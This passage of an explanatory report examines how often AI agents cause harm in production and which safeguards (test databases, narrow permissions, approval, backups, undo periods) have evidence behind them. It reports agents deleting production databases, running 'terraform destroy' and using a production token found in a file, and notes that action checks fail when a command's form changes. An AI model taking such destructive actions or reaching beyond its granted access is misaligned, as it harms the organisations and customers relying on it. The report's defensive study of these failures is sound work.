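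These are common integration problems, and a company that installs an agent should expect them even if the model is excellent. Many are easy to notice because the program stops, but others give no warning, as when one database program failed to report an error in a deletion. The faults in the sample come mostly from general frameworks, and only 37 come from finished applications. The sample also includes only faults that somebody reported and repaired, so it can't show how often an agent misunderstands a particular site.

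### Why the catalogues give no failure rate

Like the official inquiries, the catalogues record failures but not successful tasks, so no one can calculate a failure rate from them. AI companies with engineers inside customers' organisations are better placed to count both.

The catalogues also miss some failures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title in two public repositories. The first had 20 and the second had 16, but only six were in both. If the lists were independent, the first would have caught about 6/16 of all such incidents, which puts the total at 20 ÷ (6/16), or about 53. The two lists together contain only 30. The estimate is rough because both repositories rely on news reports and so tend to catch the same incidents, which lowers it, while incidents that are in both but have "agent" in only one title raise it. Neither repository includes errors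 that nobody noticed.

The percentages from Shah and colleagues have a similar limit. Their sample contains only faults, so 28.0% is the share of faults that came from mismatched formats and doesn't measure how often runs fail.

Wang, Alam and colleagues come closer to a rate, because they ran agents repeatedly on 108 rebuilt versions of incidents. Nearly every version had a matched control that lacked only the hazard the report blamed. Five recent models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. These figures describe what happens once an agent meets a known trap. The overall rate of harm would be

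share of tasks with a hazard × chance of harm when there is one.

If an agent has a 25% chance of causing harm when a task contains a hazard, and one task in 100 contains one, it does damage once in 400 tasks on average. The rate falls to once in 400,000 if only one task in 100,000 contains a hazard. Nobody has measured how common these hazards are, but legacy sites probably have more of them than most sites do.

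The experiment does show that the setting matters greatly. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between the five models. However, the models were fairly similar in ability, and stronger ones may differ more. On the 63 incidents that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could complete, it caused harm in 12% of runs, while the rates for the other five ranged from 15% to 35%.

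Not every famous mistake recurred. Two models ran a rebuilt case of "terraform destroy" with an old state file twelve times in all and never deleted the real equipment, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. The original report may also have left out details that made the agent's choice seem reasonable at the time, in which case the rebuilt case would lack them too.

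In this collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. People were also using agents more and giving them more to do, so the rise does not necessarily mean agents became less reliable.

### How companies run agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how practitioners build and run agents. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses and interviewed 20 teams. They based their main results on the 86 responses about systems in pilot or full use.

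Most of these agents had little freedom. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which prepares insurance approval requests for doctors, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It can choose only how to do each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks.

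Teams also limited what a mistake could damage. An agent that investigates service outages could write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system. Other agents worked in an isolated copy until their changes passed a set of checks, and some had only the permissions of the employee using them. About half of the systems served a company's own staff, who could spot errors before they reached customers. People checked the output in 74% of the systems whose teams answered that question.

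In five of the 20 interviews, fitting the agent to legacy systems and their security rules limited what it could do or where the company could use it. These teams apparently gave the agent less to do at difficult sites. That may be wise, but it means a successful agent at an old company may never have worked with the company's most unusual systems.

Short runs make sense because small chances of error add up over many steps. But limiting the number of steps does little to prevent damage from a single destructive command, and one command caused each of the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions.

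The survey describes what teams did in 2025, and they may since have let stronger models run for longer. It covers systems that reached pilot or full use, mostly drawn from the researchers' professional networks. It leaves out systems that companies abandoned earlier, whose teams may have used the same limits.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of agents in its own research and, unlike the catalogues, estimates what share of tasks succeed. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share completed without help was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23%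 in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

Agents were improving quickly, but the kind of work still made a bigger difference. The gap between monitoring and serving code was 54 percentage points, more than twice the improvement over seven months on the two-to-four-hour tasks. Serving code may be harder because it has to fit a large existing system, or its tasks may have been longer.

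*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents fail three quarters of such coding tasks, but some of these were not failures in the usual sense. The measure is completion without help, so a task that needed one human correction would also count as a failure. OpenAI's staff also know the models unusually well and can choose which tasks to give them. An old payroll office has neither advantage, although many of its tasks are easier.

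### Which precautions have evidence behind them

Separate test databases are the safeguard with the clearest support. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, which was used for both development and the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated this situation in a project whose tests erased and rebuilt a table in the production database. Agents that ran the tests to check their repairs destroyed the live records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live records survived all 15 runs.

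That result is almost true by definition, since a test can't erase a database it never connects to. It is hard to make the separation complete. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could read a file containing a token that worked in production. A test copy therefore protects the live system only if the agent can't obtain the live system's credentials.

Good evidence also supports narrow permissions. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested checks outside the model, such as limited credentials, spending caps and lists of allowed actions. Across the five models, agents caused harm in 26 of 730 runs with such checks, or 3.6%. The checks worked much less well when they recognised only one form of an action. When the researchers changed the form but kept the effect in a smaller set of incidents, the harm rate rose to 28%. Grigorev similarly told Rootly that limiting what an agent can reach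 matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

In the same experiment, no harm occurred in the 135 runs that required a person's approval, but the "person" was a program that approved only what the task had asked for. Real people are less consistent. Grigorev, for example, saw the agent announce "terraform destroy" and did not object. One model also finished fewer tasks when approval was required, 7 of 27 (26%) compared with 40% without any defence. Approval should work best if the system shows the reviewer exactly what a command will delete.

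Written rules were much less effective. Crane's project had explicit safety rules, but the agent still deleted the database. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested rules and warnings on the incidents that each model had repeated most often.

| Change to the rebuilt incident | Runs that still caused harm, range across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A note unrelated to the hazard | 83–98% |
| The user repeats the rule | 67–80% |
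| A note naming the hazard | 58–82% |
| The task names a safe way to do the work | 17–60% |
| A note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

The warnings appeared each time a tool returned a result, so the agent had already received one when it chose the harmful step. A company could cheaply add similar warnings to its own tools. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning, so warnings don't protect against a hazard that everyone at the site has forgotten.

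The evidence for keeping working backups is strong, though it comes from incidents rather than experiments. Both companies recovered only because their suppliers held copies that the founders could not see. A backup that the agent can delete along with the original offers little protection. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform, and every night a program restores the latest backup and checks that it can read the data. Few companies seem to test their backups this thoroughly, though doing so is the only way to find out in advance whether they work.

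An undo period works in a similar way. Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) began keeping volumes deleted by programs for 48 hours before erasing them. Its own agent also presents changes for review before applying them. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto), a customer without a backup thought that this agent had destroyed a database, but according to an automatic reply, the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", meaning it had never happened. One anecdote is weak evidence, but these safeguards can work whatever caused the agent's mistake, as long as somebody notices it in time. PocketOS's customers noticed the deletion by the next morning, whereas a wrong status code might go unnoticed for months.

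There is less direct evidence for staged release (giving an agent to a few users before the rest). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. During that use, the model failed in new ways that the tests before release had missed, and OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. This single example comes from a company that could watch its own staff closely, so it supports a small first release only where someone is looking for problems.

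Limits on the number of steps an agent can take are based mainly on custom. Pan and colleagues found such limits in most systems but did not compare similar agents with and without them, so we don't know whether 10 steps is safer than 50, or whether reviewers caught the errors that mattered. A company could find out by recording how often its reviewers correct the agent and whether those corrections become rarer as runs get shorter.
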